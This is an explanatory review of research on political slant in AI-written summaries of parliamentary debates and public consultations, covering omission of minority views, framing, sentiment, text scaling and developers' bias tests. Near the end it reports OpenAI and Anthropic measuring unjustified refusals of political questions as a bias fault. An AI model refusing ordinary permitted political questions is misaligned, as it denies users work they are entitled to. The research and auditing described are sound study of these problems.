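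Topic can mislead in the same way, as Steen and Markert showed with two simple programs that summarised news articles. One picked sentences without regard to gender, taking six from sports articles, one from family articles and three from the rest. The other deliberately picked sentences with male words from sports articles and sentences with female words from family articles. Only 14% of the gendered words in the sports articles were female, compared with 49% in the family articles. On one dataset, the program that disregarded gender got a bias score of 0.14 and the one that selected by gender got only 0.10, even after the researchers adjusted for the overall balance of male and female words in the articles. A gap between parties could arise this way if the parties spoke in different debates and the models summarised some of those debates more fully.

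Comparing members only with others in the same debate would deal with most differences in topic. It would also help with the problem that the 1,242 speeches are not independent observations, since speeches in the same debate share a summary and many members spoke more than once. The published formula has no term for the debate or the speaker, so the true uncertainty about the party gap may be larger than the charts show. The comparison should also account for language, because the party groups draw members from different countries.

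A member's role may matter as well. In a national parliament, ministers explain policies while the opposition criticises them. The European Parliament has no such division, but its members speak for or against a report. Cunningham and colleagues used argument networks and found evidence that summaries overstate support for proposals. In the first of their two debates, only 26% of provisions kept the same balance of support and opposition in Sonnet's summary, and 19% in Haiku's. If left-of-centre groups backed more of the proposals in the 50 debates, summaries that favour supporters would appear to favour the left.

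One detail from the second debate fits a party lean better. In the network for Haiku's summary, the only argument against continuing the Better Regulation programme came from Kyriacos Triantaphyllides, of the Cypriot left-wing party AKEL. The network for Sonnet's summary also had objections from Godfrey Bloom of the UK Independence Party and Andreas Mölzer of Austria's Freedom Party. This evidence concerns a single provision and depends on software having linked the arguments correctly. A better test would follow the same parties through a change of government. If the advantage moved to whichever party took office, role would be the more likely cause.

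Another doubt is that the debates have been public for about 20 years, so the speeches, or commentary on them, may have been in the models' training data. When Steen and Markert changed people's names in old news articles, summarisers sometimes restored the original names. A model trained on material about a debate might likewise give fuller accounts of members who were widely quoted at the time. Using debates held after a model's training ended would rule this out.

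Finally, BERTScore measures similar wording, so a party could score higher because its vocabulary is closer to the models'. To check this, researchers could list the arguments in a sample of speeches from each party and have people record which ones the summaries convey and attribute correctly. If the summaries still reported more of left-of-centre members' arguments after matching for debate, length, language and role, the case for a party slant would be much stronger. Swapping the party labels could then show whether the party's name itself affects the summary.

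There seems to be no published replication in another parliament. In *Machine Minds and Political Divides*, Greene, Cross and Greene compare the political positions expressed in speeches with those in AI summaries, but those speeches also come from the European Parliament, and two of the three researchers worked on the original study. Canada's House of Commons would be a good place for a new test. It publishes its debates in English and French, so researchers could score each summary against a text in the same language, and they could use debates too recent for the models to have seen.

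## Do summaries of public consultations drop minority opinions?

A member of parliament who reads a summary of a debate can notice that it left out their speech. People who answer a public consultation are much less likely to notice if a summary omits their point. They usually see only their own response, and nobody expects a summary of thousands of comments to mention each one. If only three people raised a point, perhaps nobody who reads the summary will know it is missing.

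Canada's industry department, ISED, which built ParlBrief, also used language models to analyze a consultation on the country's AI strategy. *An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026) reports that the government received 64,600 responses to 26 questions and used four models to find common themes. A search for common themes can easily miss rare opinions. The official summary does not make clear who held the views it reports, or how many people did, according to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*.

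Geist argued that the government had made opinion look more united than it was. Scassa explains in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that Geist ran the government's AI task force reports through two other models and got different results from the official ones. The difference alone doesn't show which summary left something out. Scassa adds that human summarisers slant their summaries all the time.

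### Early studies of tweets

The earliest research on this problem used tweets and much simpler programs than today's models. Anurag Shandilya and others first raised the problem, and *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (Dash, Shandilya and colleagues, 2018) then tested eight programs that summarise by picking out existing tweets. The test used 2,120 tweets about the 2016 US presidential election, of which 62% favoured the Republicans, 31% favoured the Democrats and 7% were neutral. Each program picked 50 tweets without labels showing which side each one favoured.

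A proportional selection would have contained 31 pro-Republican tweets, 15 or 16 pro-Democratic ones and three or four neutral ones. The program LUHN picked 34, 13 and 3, while SumBasic picked 27, 23 and none. Four of the eight programs picked more pro-Republican tweets than a proportional selection would have, and four picked fewer. The quality of the tweets was similar in all three groups, so it doesn't explain these differences. Evidently, a program can shift the political balance in either direction even if it has no information about politics.

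Dash and colleagues also borrowed a rule from US employment regulators that counts a group as underrepresented if its selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. LUHN picked 2.6% of the pro-Republican tweets and 2.0% of the pro-Democratic ones. The ratio is 76%, so the pro-Democratic tweets count as underrepresented.

Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024), in *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*, moved on to models that write their own sentences. They tested nine versions of BART, T5 and GPT-2, all of them now long out of date, on sets of 20 political tweets. A classifier labelled each sentence of a summary as left-leaning or right-leaning. With only two sides, their score simplifies to

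score = left's share of the tweets − left's share of the summary

A negative score means that the summary overrepresents left-leaning content. When 75% of the tweets leaned right, all nine models scored between −0.20 and −0.35, because left-leaning content made up a quarter of the input but between 45% and 60% of the summaries. When 75% of the tweets leaned left, the scores were much closer to zero, from −0.04 to 0.12.

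Huang and colleagues concluded that the models leaned left. Some of the effect could instead come from a tendency to give each side equal space, since a model that always did so would score −0.25 on the mostly right-leaning tweets and 0.25 on the mostly left-leaning ones. The smaller BART model's scores of −0.23 and 0.12 partly fit that pattern. GPT-2 scored −0.28 and −0.01, which looks much more like a left lean. Either way, these models gave a left-leaning minority too much space rather than too little.

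In later work with newer language models, the same researchers found that framing prompts in terms of frequencies made summaries of opinions fairer, especially with larger models (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025, *REFER*).

### DeliberationBank

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* examines how well a summary represents each person who contributed, whereas the tweet studies counted each side's share of the summary. Its researchers put each of ten questions to 300 Americans and collected 3,000 written opinions, which form part of the DeliberationBank dataset. Five of the questions, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, had two opposing answers. The other five, such as how AI had changed people's lives, were open-ended.

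Five models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. The researchers then recruited another 4,500 people, six for each summary. Each wrote an opinion on the question, rated the summary from 1 to 5 and compared it with another. They judged four things:

- *representativeness*, how well the summary reflected their own perspective
- *informativeness*, how much useful information it gave
- *neutrality*, whether it was balanced
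- *policy approval*, whether they would approve of policymakers using it

Having people check every summary against every opinion would be too expensive, so the researchers trained a small judge model, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of the 4,500 sets of ratings. Given a question, one person's opinion and a summary, it predicts the four ratings. On the remaining 900 sets, its average correlation with people's ratings was about 0.48. The next best model in that test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged about 0.20.

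Some of that advantage came from the training examples. Given five rated examples first, GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.37 on representativeness, compared with 0.47 for DeliberationJudge. DeliberationJudge did much worse on two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible work, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.23. A council would need to collect new ratings before using it on a rent-cap consultation.

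The researchers used DeliberationJudge to score 18 models on summaries of between 10 and 300 opinions. The average score over all four dimensions ranged from 0.55 for the smallest model to 0.62 for GPT-5-Mini. The researchers had rescaled the ratings, so these averages correspond to roughly 3.4 and 4.0 out of 5. Scores rose with the number of opinions up to about 100, then levelled off. But a summary can get a good average if it represents most people well and a few badly.

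### Who counts as a minority?

To test whether summaries drop minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country, and how AI had changed people's lives. They also asked participants whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States, and treated those who said yes as a minority.

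Every model's summaries represented this minority less well than they represented everyone else. The gap in representativeness was as large as 0.08 on tariffs (about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale) and about 0.02 on AI (about 0.2 of a point).

People can be wrong about how unusual their opinions are, so the researchers also used software to find rare ones. It turned each opinion into an embedding, then grouped opinions about tariffs by whether they were positive, negative or neutral, and opinions about AI by topic. Within each group, an opinion counted as rare if the space around its embedding was much emptier than the space around its 20 nearest neighbours. On tariffs, the researchers took the rarest tenth of each group, 108 opinions in all.

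The summaries also represented rare opinions less well, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers repeated the test on all ten original questions, the average gap was 0.036 and was similar for every model. In the two-question study, random groups the same size as the minorities showed gaps of only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size alone does not explain the result.

The two methods mostly picked out different opinions, with fewer than 10% of all the listed opinions appearing on both lists. One person who reported feeling in the minority wrote that more data was needed to judge the tariffs, which is not an unusual opinion. The software picked out one person who used AI to help brew kombucha and another who thought tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race. Neither had reported feeling in the minority.

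This is fairly strong evidence that the judge gives lower scores to minority opinions, but weaker evidence that the summaries omit them. Random errors by the judge should mostly average out over 1,000 opinions, but a tendency to mark down unusual or hesitant opinions would remain. The researchers could check for this tendency by adding a rare opinion to a summary and seeing whether its author's score rises to the level of everyone else's.

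The prompt may also have contributed to the omission, because it asked for "an overall summary of the comments" and did not mention minority views. A model that left out the mention of kombucha was arguably following its instructions.

An earlier abstract of *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* reported that comment order also biased the summaries. The current version reports no meaningful order effect in tests of two models on lists of 500 and 1,000 comments, but *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) still cites the study for the earlier finding.

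### When is a lost opinion a political slant?

Leaving out rare opinions slants a summary politically only if the omitted opinions lean one way. If a summariser drops unusual arguments for tariffs as often as unusual arguments against them, the summary is less varied but not slanted.

The DeliberationBank study doesn't show which of these happened. One method used software to find unusual reasons among people who took the same position, so it did not treat the less popular position as a minority. The other method relied on how people felt. The researchers had labelled each opinion on tariffs as positive, negative or neutral, but they did not report separate scores for the two sides, which would be the most useful comparison for an audit of slant.

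A summariser with no political preference can still create a slant by keeping the most common points. Suppose 100 people respond to a consultation, 70 from a large party and 30 from a small one, and each person makes one point. Each party's supporters split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% across four points of their own. The large party's points are then made by 28, 21, 14 and 7 people, and the small party's by 12, 9, 6 and 3.

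| Points the summary has room for | Large party's points kept | Small party's points kept | Places in proportion to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2.1 and 0.9 |
| 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2.8 and 1.2 |
| 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4.2 and 1.8 |

The shortest summary leaves out the small party's case entirely, even though the rule doesn't take party support into account. All three summaries favour the large party if the baseline is an equal share of each side's points. If the baseline is the number of people on each side, the two longer summaries are close to fair and only the shortest is far from it. These omissions become a slant over many consultations if the same party's supporters are usually outnumbered.

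The same thing can happen when the sides are equal in size. Suppose 50 people on one side share three reasons, and 50 on the other give ten different reasons, each held by five people. A summary with room for three points will contain only the first side's reasons, unless the summariser merges some of the ten into a broader theme.

AI summaries could also drop minority opinions if models favour one kind of argument. *DOCKET* (2026) compared comments that people and language models wrote on proposed US regulations. Procedural claims made up 60% of the models' claims but 16% of people's, and the models included almost no personal experience. The paper suggests that AI summaries of comments would have the same weakness, though it did not test summaries. If it is right, such summaries will favour whichever side argues more about procedure and less from experience.

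An auditor can test whether rarity causes the slant by comparing points that are about equally rare. In the example, seven people made the large party's least common point and six made the small party's third most common one. If a summariser keeps such points equally often for both parties over many consultations, its tendency to keep common points probably explains the slant. If it keeps one party's points more often, the auditor should look for another cause, such as the type of argument or a political leaning in the model. Prompting the summariser to include minority views might fix a slant caused by rarity, but not necessarily one with another cause.

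### Minorities inside Swiss parties

A party's official statement can also leave out views that some of its members hold. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tested whether AI could write statements that represented more of a party's internal groups than its press releases did. Simulated lawmakers judged the statements. Each was a language model with access to a structured record of one real Swiss lawmaker's votes and speeches from 2003 to 2023.

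The study covered 138 lawmakers from six parties and 12 proposals that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. For each proposal, the simulated lawmakers in a party stated their positions, and another model wrote four short statements meant to represent them all. The simulated lawmakers commented on each statement, and software converted their comments into ratings from 1 to 5. The model then used the highest-rated statement and the comments on it to write four new ones. This process ran for five rounds.

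To measure the result, Gudiño-Rosero divided each party into factions according to how its real members had voted. A statement covered a faction if the faction rated it at least 3.75 on average. If a party had factions of five, four, two and two lawmakers, a statement that satisfied only the two largest would cover half the factions. Small factions therefore count as much as large ones, whereas justified representation protects only groups above a certain size.

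The table shows how often the AI statements after five rounds covered clearly more factions than the party's press release. The speech-based results use ratings derived directly from what the real lawmakers said about the proposals. The last column shows how closely the simulated lawmakers' ratings of press releases matched the speech-based ratings.

| Party | AI statements did better | Speech-based results | Correlation |
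|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 7 of 9 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 | 0.54 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 | 0.25 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 | 0.43 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 | 0.22 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 | – |

The AI statements helped least in the two socially conservative parties, which would be a problem if every party used the system. However, the simulations matched some parties poorly, especially the Swiss People's Party and The Centre. The result for FDP.The Liberals changed substantially when the ratings came from speeches.

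The comparison also favours the AI statements. A model wrote them from the simulated lawmakers' positions and revised them using those lawmakers' comments, and the same simulated lawmakers then scored them. The press releases didn't draw on these positions or comments, and parties write them partly to persuade voters and appear united.

A statement can cover every faction and still hide the disagreement between them, as Gudiño-Rosero acknowledges. In one example, The Centre's press release and the AI statement both opposed a proposed climate fund, but the AI statement added concerns about centralisation and the burden on Switzerland's cantons and presented them as the view of the whole party. A consultation summary that blended opinions in this way would include minority concerns without showing that they came from a minority.

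### What government tools check

One government tool has a separate step for rare views. The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes software that has analysed about 200,000 consultation responses. Language models produce separate lists of main themes and "golden insights", which are points that only a few people made but that could matter for policy. Officials review both lists, and the software then checks every response against the approved themes.

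On 11 questions that researchers had already analysed by hand, the tool found about 75% of the main themes they had identified. In live consultations it found 90%, but the reviewers had seen the tool's themes before settling on their own list, which may have influenced them.

The human review is better at catching missing main themes than missing rare ones. Officials read a random sample large enough to be about 95% confident that they have not missed a main theme. A sample of 100 responses has a 63% chance of including a view held by 1% of respondents, but only about a 10% chance of including one held by 0.1%. Reading 100 responses takes one to five hours, so officials are unlikely to find many very rare views this way.

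The Department for Transport found no systematic differences in accuracy between demographic groups, but its evaluation describes no equivalent test for political opinion. The tool can extract themes separately from people who agree with a proposal and people who disagree. In the example with 100 respondents, this would give the small party its own list of points, regardless of the large party's size. Officials could also use the data on whether respondents agree or disagree to check whether the tool misses more of one side's themes than the other's.

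Such a check will matter more as these tools spread. The British government plans to make Consult, its tool for analysing consultations, available across government in 2027, according to its guidance page *Consult* (2026).

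## How are emphasis and framing measured?

Suppose the summary of the rent-cap hearing conveys four arguments from each side, and everyone accepts that split as fair. Counting the arguments would show no slant, but the summary could still present one side's case more favourably. In these invented examples, every change helps the cap's supporters, even if both versions are accurate.

| Sign | Before | After |
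|---|---|---|
| Share of words | 100 words on each side's case | 150 words on the case for the cap, 50 on the case against |
| Order | Developers said building would stop. Tenants said rents had jumped. | Tenants said rents had jumped. Developers said building would stop. |
| Detail | One tenant's rent rose by 40%. One builder shelved 120 flats. | One tenant's rent rose by 40%. One builder changed its plans. |
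| Reasons | Landlords opposed the cap because it would not cover repairs. | Landlords opposed the cap. |
| Reporting verbs | A landlord noted that repair costs had doubled. | A landlord claimed that repair costs had doubled. |
| Labels | The landlords' association criticised the rent cap. | The landlord lobby criticised the tenant protection plan. |
| Last word | Tenants said rents were too high. Landlords replied that costs had risen. | Landlords said costs had risen. Tenants replied that rents had risen faster. |

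Most of these signs are easy to count. An auditor can count the words given to each side's case and the figures and examples that support each argument, and record which side comes first and which gets the last reply. The auditor also needs the same counts for the transcript. Suppose supporters come first in 120 of 200 summaries. If each side were equally likely to come first, a split that uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. But if supporters also spoke first in 120 of the hearings, the summariser may be following the order of the transcript.

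Reasons are harder to count, because someone has to decide whether one statement supports another. When Cunningham and colleagues asked experts on EU politics to classify the links between arguments, agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.30 to 0.54 depending on the topic.

*SumREN* (2022), on summarising reported speech in news, lists reporting verbs to search for, from "affirm" and "confirm" to "allege" and "insinuate". An auditor would have to sort the verbs by whether they suggest that a statement is true ("noted"), suggest doubt ("claimed") or do neither ("said"), and then compare the counts for the two sides. An auditor could also use verb counts to find differences between summarisers. In an example from *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), Perplexity's Comet browser wrote that an article "argues that"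 blaming Donald Trump for a problem is misleading, while Microsoft's Edge wrote that the same article "discusses whether" Trump is responsible.

Reporting words can affect language models too. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) found that, in all seven configurations tested, putting "someone said that" before new information made models more likely to move their probability estimates in the opposite direction from the expected one. A judge model might therefore treat two sides differently if a summary attributes one side's points to speakers and states the other's as fact.

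To measure slant in labels, the auditor needs a list of the terms each side prefers and should count only those the summariser uses in its own voice, not those it quotes.

### Emotional tone and sentiment

The simplest automatic tool is a word list. LIWC, for example, counts words in set categories and produces a tone score that is higher for more positive text. *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* (2026) used it on online comments before and after a language model revised them. Under one text-only strategy, scores above 50 tended to fall and scores below 50 tended to rise. If a summariser did the same to remarks by enthusiastic supporters and angry opponents, the average tone might hardly change, so an auditor should score each side separately.

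Word lists also miss meaning. "The cap will not be a disaster" contains an alarming word but defends the cap, while "I cannot support this" expresses opposition without any emotional word.

Tone and position can move in different directions, so a tone score is a poor substitute for a measure of position. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write essays on whether money leads to happiness. Extensive use of a language model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took neither side, although participants chose how much to use it. In a separate test, models that edited older essays by students about self-driving cars roughly doubled the emotional language, both positive and negative. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports less incivility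 but more polarised political positions after ChatGPT's release.

Sentiment classifiers can score the sentiment a text expresses towards a particular person or organisation. Huang and colleagues compared the sentiment of news articles and their summaries towards the two most frequently named entities. Four prompts meant to reduce bias changed the share of neutral sentences but did little to bring the summaries' sentiment towards those entities closer to that of the articles. Having a model choose the fairest of several summaries didn't help much either.

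This instrument has two weaknesses when applied to debates. First, many arguments are about a policy and don't mention anyone by name. Second, an accurate summary of an opposition member's attack on the minister will contain negative sentiment towards the minister, so the auditor has to separate the speaker's opinion from the summariser's.

The classifier may itself be biased. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026) cites an experiment in which sentiment labels for identical phrases changed when researchers substituted a different political target. An auditor can check for this by swapping the names in a sample of sentences and scoring them again.

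### Changes in sentiment from source to summary

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to classify each source and its summary as positive, negative or neutral, and counted a "framing change" whenever the two labels differed. They tested four summarisers, all now old, on 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN.

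| Model | Reviews with a changed label | Interviews with a changed label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |

The interviews are closer to political debates, and their labels changed more often for every model except Phi-3 Mini. However, many of the changes cancel out. GPT-3.5 Turbo turned 11.2% of the interviews from negative to neutral and 8.6% from neutral to negative, so the share of negative texts fell by only 2.6 percentage points even though almost a quarter of the labels changed. Direct switches between positive and negative were rare.

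Some of the changes may be classification errors. In one example, a reviewer praises a tablet's apps and speed, then complains about its storage, speakers and battery and returns it. GPT-4o-mini classified the review as neutral and the summary as negative. The summary cut some of the praise, but a person might well have called both texts negative. Classifying reworded versions of the same texts would show how often the label changes because of wording alone.

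The remedies had little effect on this measure. Making negative words less likely as Llama 3 8B wrote summaries reduced its rate on reviews from 14.5% to 13.6%. Telling the model to avoid framing bias reduced its rate on interviews from 21.9% to 21.0%.

### Frame In, Frame Out

Sentiment labels would miss the difference between "a clean-air measure" and "a charge on commuters" if both descriptions sounded neutral. A frame classifier is meant to detect the interpretation. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) used this approach in *Frame In, Frame Out* on 15,499 summaries that 27 systems produced from BBC News articles. They counted a summary as framed if its selection, emphasis or wording made one interpretation stand out. For example, the BBC's summary of one article reported that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages, while a system's summary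 described "a growing scandal" over meat products.

Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed. An expert in linguistics also labelled 320 of the summaries, consulting a second expert on uncertain cases, and agreement with the models' majority vote was moderately good (kappa 0.62). Experts judged 77.8% of the summaries that the models called framed to be framed, along with 16.3% of those that the models called unframed. Pastorino and Moosavi used these figures to correct the framing rates. If the models call a share f of a system's summaries framed, the corrected rate is

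rate = 0.778f + 0.163(1 − f)

The human-written summaries had a corrected framing rate of about 53% for political news and 31% for health and science. These rates imply that the models had labelled about 60% and 24% of the summaries as framed before correction. The correction therefore narrows the differences, and no system can score below 16.3% or above 77.8%.

Larger systems such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama often had higher framing rates than the human writers, and in political news nearly all of them did. Smaller systems such as BART and FLAN-T5 often had lower rates than the human writers, but Pastorino and Moosavi warn that some of the smaller systems' summaries were too poor to express a frame clearly. Systems with extra training on the BBC summaries had rates 8 to 19 percentage points lower than their base versions (95% confidence interval). Perhaps they had learned the BBC's restrained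 style. If so, training on a parliament's own minutes might have a similar effect.

The comparison with human writers is less certain than the comparison between systems. All 320 expert labels were for machine-written summaries, but the same correction was applied to human-written ones. If the three models make different errors on human writing, the rates for human writers will be wrong. Length may also matter. Framed texts averaged 147 words and unframed ones 83, although the correlation was weak (0.19).

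The labels don't record which side a frame favours, so a high framing rate is not evidence of slant. To measure slant, coders would have to record whose interpretation each summary adopts, and do the same for the transcript.

### Placing speeches and summaries on one line

Text scaling gives each text a position on a line, for example from left to right. The widely used program Wordfish does this from word counts. It models the expected count λ of word j in text i as

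log λᵢⱼ = αᵢ + ψⱼ + βⱼθᵢ

where αᵢ allows for the length of the text, ψⱼ for how common the word is, and βⱼ for how strongly the word separates one end of the line from the other. The text's position is θᵢ. If members at one end say "tenants' rights" and members at the other say "property rights", those phrases will help to place the texts.

Greene and colleagues planned to compare the positions of European Parliament speeches with those of their AI summaries. Cunningham and colleagues' study of 50 debates measured how much of each speech a summary conveyed, but not whether it changed the speaker's apparent position. In their conference abstract, Greene and colleagues promised results for open and closed models, but none seem to have been published.

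Suppose supporters of the rent cap average −1 in their speeches and opponents average +1. If they average −0.5 and +0.5 in the summaries, the summariser has moved both sides equally towards the centre. If they average −0.8 and +0.2, it has moved opponents four times as far as supporters. The gap between the sides is 1 in both cases, so an auditor should report each side's movement as well as the gap.

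Wordfish could give misleading results here because a model's summaries share a style that the speeches lack, so the main difference in vocabulary might be between speeches and summaries rather than between left and right. Language models can instead place texts by their meaning. *Flipflopping in the European Parliament* describes using a language model to code almost 1,000 speeches and comparing the results with those from human coders and Wordfish.

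Engström, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Speech-Based Measurement of Polarization Using Text-as-Data*, had language models place Swedish parliamentary speeches from 1998 to 2022 on the same five-point scales that members used in surveys about nuclear power, defence and other issues. The party averages for each issue and year had a rank correlation above 0.85 with the survey results. This supports using language models to compare parties over many texts, but it doesn't show that the models can detect a small shift between one speech and its summary. The speeches also scored as more extreme than the survey answers, perhaps because members follow the party line in public. An auditor should therefore compare a summary with what the member said in the debate, not with a survey of the member's opinions.

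Researchers can also compare texts directly instead of using a scale. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) used embeddings to compare "neutral" summaries of 1,018 centrist news reports with left-leaning and right-leaning articles on the same events. For all four models, the better summaries were more similar to the left-leaning articles. But embeddings can also be similar because texts share facts or style, so this is weak evidence of a political position.

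### Nine models and the centre

In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) found that nine language models tended towards the centre both when rating news articles and when writing summaries. Each model summarised 1,000 articles four times, with instructions to be faithful, centrist, left-leaning or right-leaning. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the nine, then labelled every summary left, centre or right. For the faithful summaries, the correct label was the one that AllSides, a company that rates media bias, had given the article. The results for the five commercial models follow.

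| Model | Faithful summary matched the article's label | Left-leaning summary labelled left | Right-leaning summary labelled right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 44% | 95% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 89% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% | 85% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44% | 64% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41% | 52% | 32% |

Most of the mismatches were labelled centre. The other four models did worst on right-leaning summaries, of which 7% to 17% were labelled right. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training may make models more likely to use cautious language.

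The faithful summaries matter most for an audit, since a parliament would not ask for slanted ones, but their results are also the most open to doubt about the judge, Gemini. In an earlier test, Gemini rated too many of the original articles as centrist, and its published kappa implies that it matched AllSides on only about 47% of them. Its match rate for faithful summaries was 38% to 44%. The samples were different, but much of the apparent pull towards the centre could come from Gemini's labelling.

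Huang and colleagues got the opposite result with a different classifier. When 13 models summarised equal numbers of left, centre and right articles, the classifier labelled only 4% to 22% of the content centrist, instead of the expected third. The studies used different models and tasks, so both results could be right. But the training of Huang and colleagues' classifier drew on the same earlier study that supplied Kennedy and colleagues' articles and labels, so a shared source of labels evidently doesn't guarantee similar results. Running both classifiers on the same summaries would show how much of the disagreement comes from the classifiers.

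### Is a pull towards the centre neutral?

One view is that a summariser should tone down a debate. Readers can judge the case against a rent cap, for example, more easily without the insults, and a side shouldn't get a more vivid summary just because its members shouted. A summary that softens both sides' wording but keeps their reasons may be fairer than a selection of the angriest quotations.

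The other view is that a summary should preserve the strength of an objection. A member who wants a small amendment and one who will vote against the whole bill should not both appear as having "raised concerns", because officials who use summaries to gauge support for a bill need to know the difference. Softening can also create a slant if one side objects more strongly than the other. When a minister calmly defends a bill and the opposition calls it unacceptable, softening both statements changes the opposition's message more.

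Each view is reasonable for a different kind of loss. Suppose a member says, "This cap is a reckless gamble. It will stop new building, and I will vote against it."

| Summary | Loaded wording | Reason | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| She called the cap reckless and said she would vote against it. | kept | lost | kept |
| She said it would stop new building and that she would vote against it. | lost | kept | kept |
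| She raised concerns about new building. | lost | weakened | lost |

The last two summaries might score as equally mild in tone, but only the last one omits her opposition. Auditors should therefore record reasons, positions and commitments such as voting intentions separately from tone.

Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, developed a way to test whether readers can still recover what softer wording hides, using messages that people might ask a model to polish before sending. After Llama 3.1 8B polished the messages, their topic survived almost completely, but a classifier trained on the originals kept only 42% of its ability to rank them by toxicity. Retraining it on polished messages recovered 39% of the loss, bringing that ability to about 65% of its original level. The classifier could learn that mild wording sometimes hid hostility,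 but it couldn't separate messages that had become nearly the same.

A polite member can reject a bill outright, so hostility and opposition are different things. For debates, one group could rate how strongly each member objects after reading the speeches, and another after reading only the summary. The second group should know that the summariser softens language. If they still rank the members in roughly the same order as the first group, the summary has changed the tone but kept the differences in opposition. If they can't tell a mild critic from an outright opponent, the auditor can restore the omitted statement of how the member intends to vote, then test whether new readers can tell the two apart.

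## Do models' political leanings carry over into their summaries?

People who worry about the politics of language models usually mean the opinions that models express, and the evidence of a left lean is much stronger for models' answers to questions than for their summaries. Researchers have mostly studied the two tasks separately. A chatbot that argues for rent caps whenever someone asks might also favour the cap's supporters when it summarises a rent-cap hearing, but the lean may not carry over, because the transcript provides the arguments that the model would otherwise have to supply itself.

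### Asking models for their opinions

The simplest test of a model's political leanings is a political questionnaire written for people. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports the results of such quizzes for seven chatbots, five mainstream and two more overtly political. Only Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, had changed much in response to the shift in Washington's politics.

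The usual objection to questionnaires is that they force an answer. A model that would normally set out both sides of the death penalty has to choose between "agree" and "disagree", and its choice may change when someone rewords the statement or reverses the options. The score then depends partly on how the researcher wrote the questionnaire. *Beyond partisan leaning* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) raises the related problem that earlier studies often had models play a persona or relied on ready-made ideological types, which may create artificial framing effects.

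Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, objects that quizzes don't resemble what people do with chatbots. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a different test by Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, and more than 10,000 Americans rated the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, so the result doesn't depend on raters from one party. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, whose average rating was statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

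Omission can contribute to this impression. On the death penalty, an answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba supported abolition because execution gives nobody a second chance. It didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and raters judged it left-leaning. But raters can miss an omission if they have never heard the missing argument, and Hall acknowledges that what people perceive as neutral is not always accurate.

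### The developers' own tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sets the goal that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction and describes how to measure such bias. According to The Decoder, OpenAI looks for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, refusing political questions without good reason, and "asymmetric coverage", which means favouring one side of an ambiguous topic.

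Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports that asymmetric coverage, the fault closest to omission in a summary, was among the most common faults when bias appeared. It also reports that GPT-5 showed 30% less bias overall than earlier models, but asymmetric coverage may have fallen by more or less than that. Strongly liberal prompts still drew more bias than conservative ones, though the gap was smaller in GPT-5.

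Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests for even-handedness with pairs of opposite requests. For example, one prompt asks a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, a US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and the other asks it to argue that the law weakens it. The test checks whether the two answers are equally detailed and engaged, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refuses, according to eWeek's *Anthropic*. Fortune (2025) reports even-handedness scores of 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

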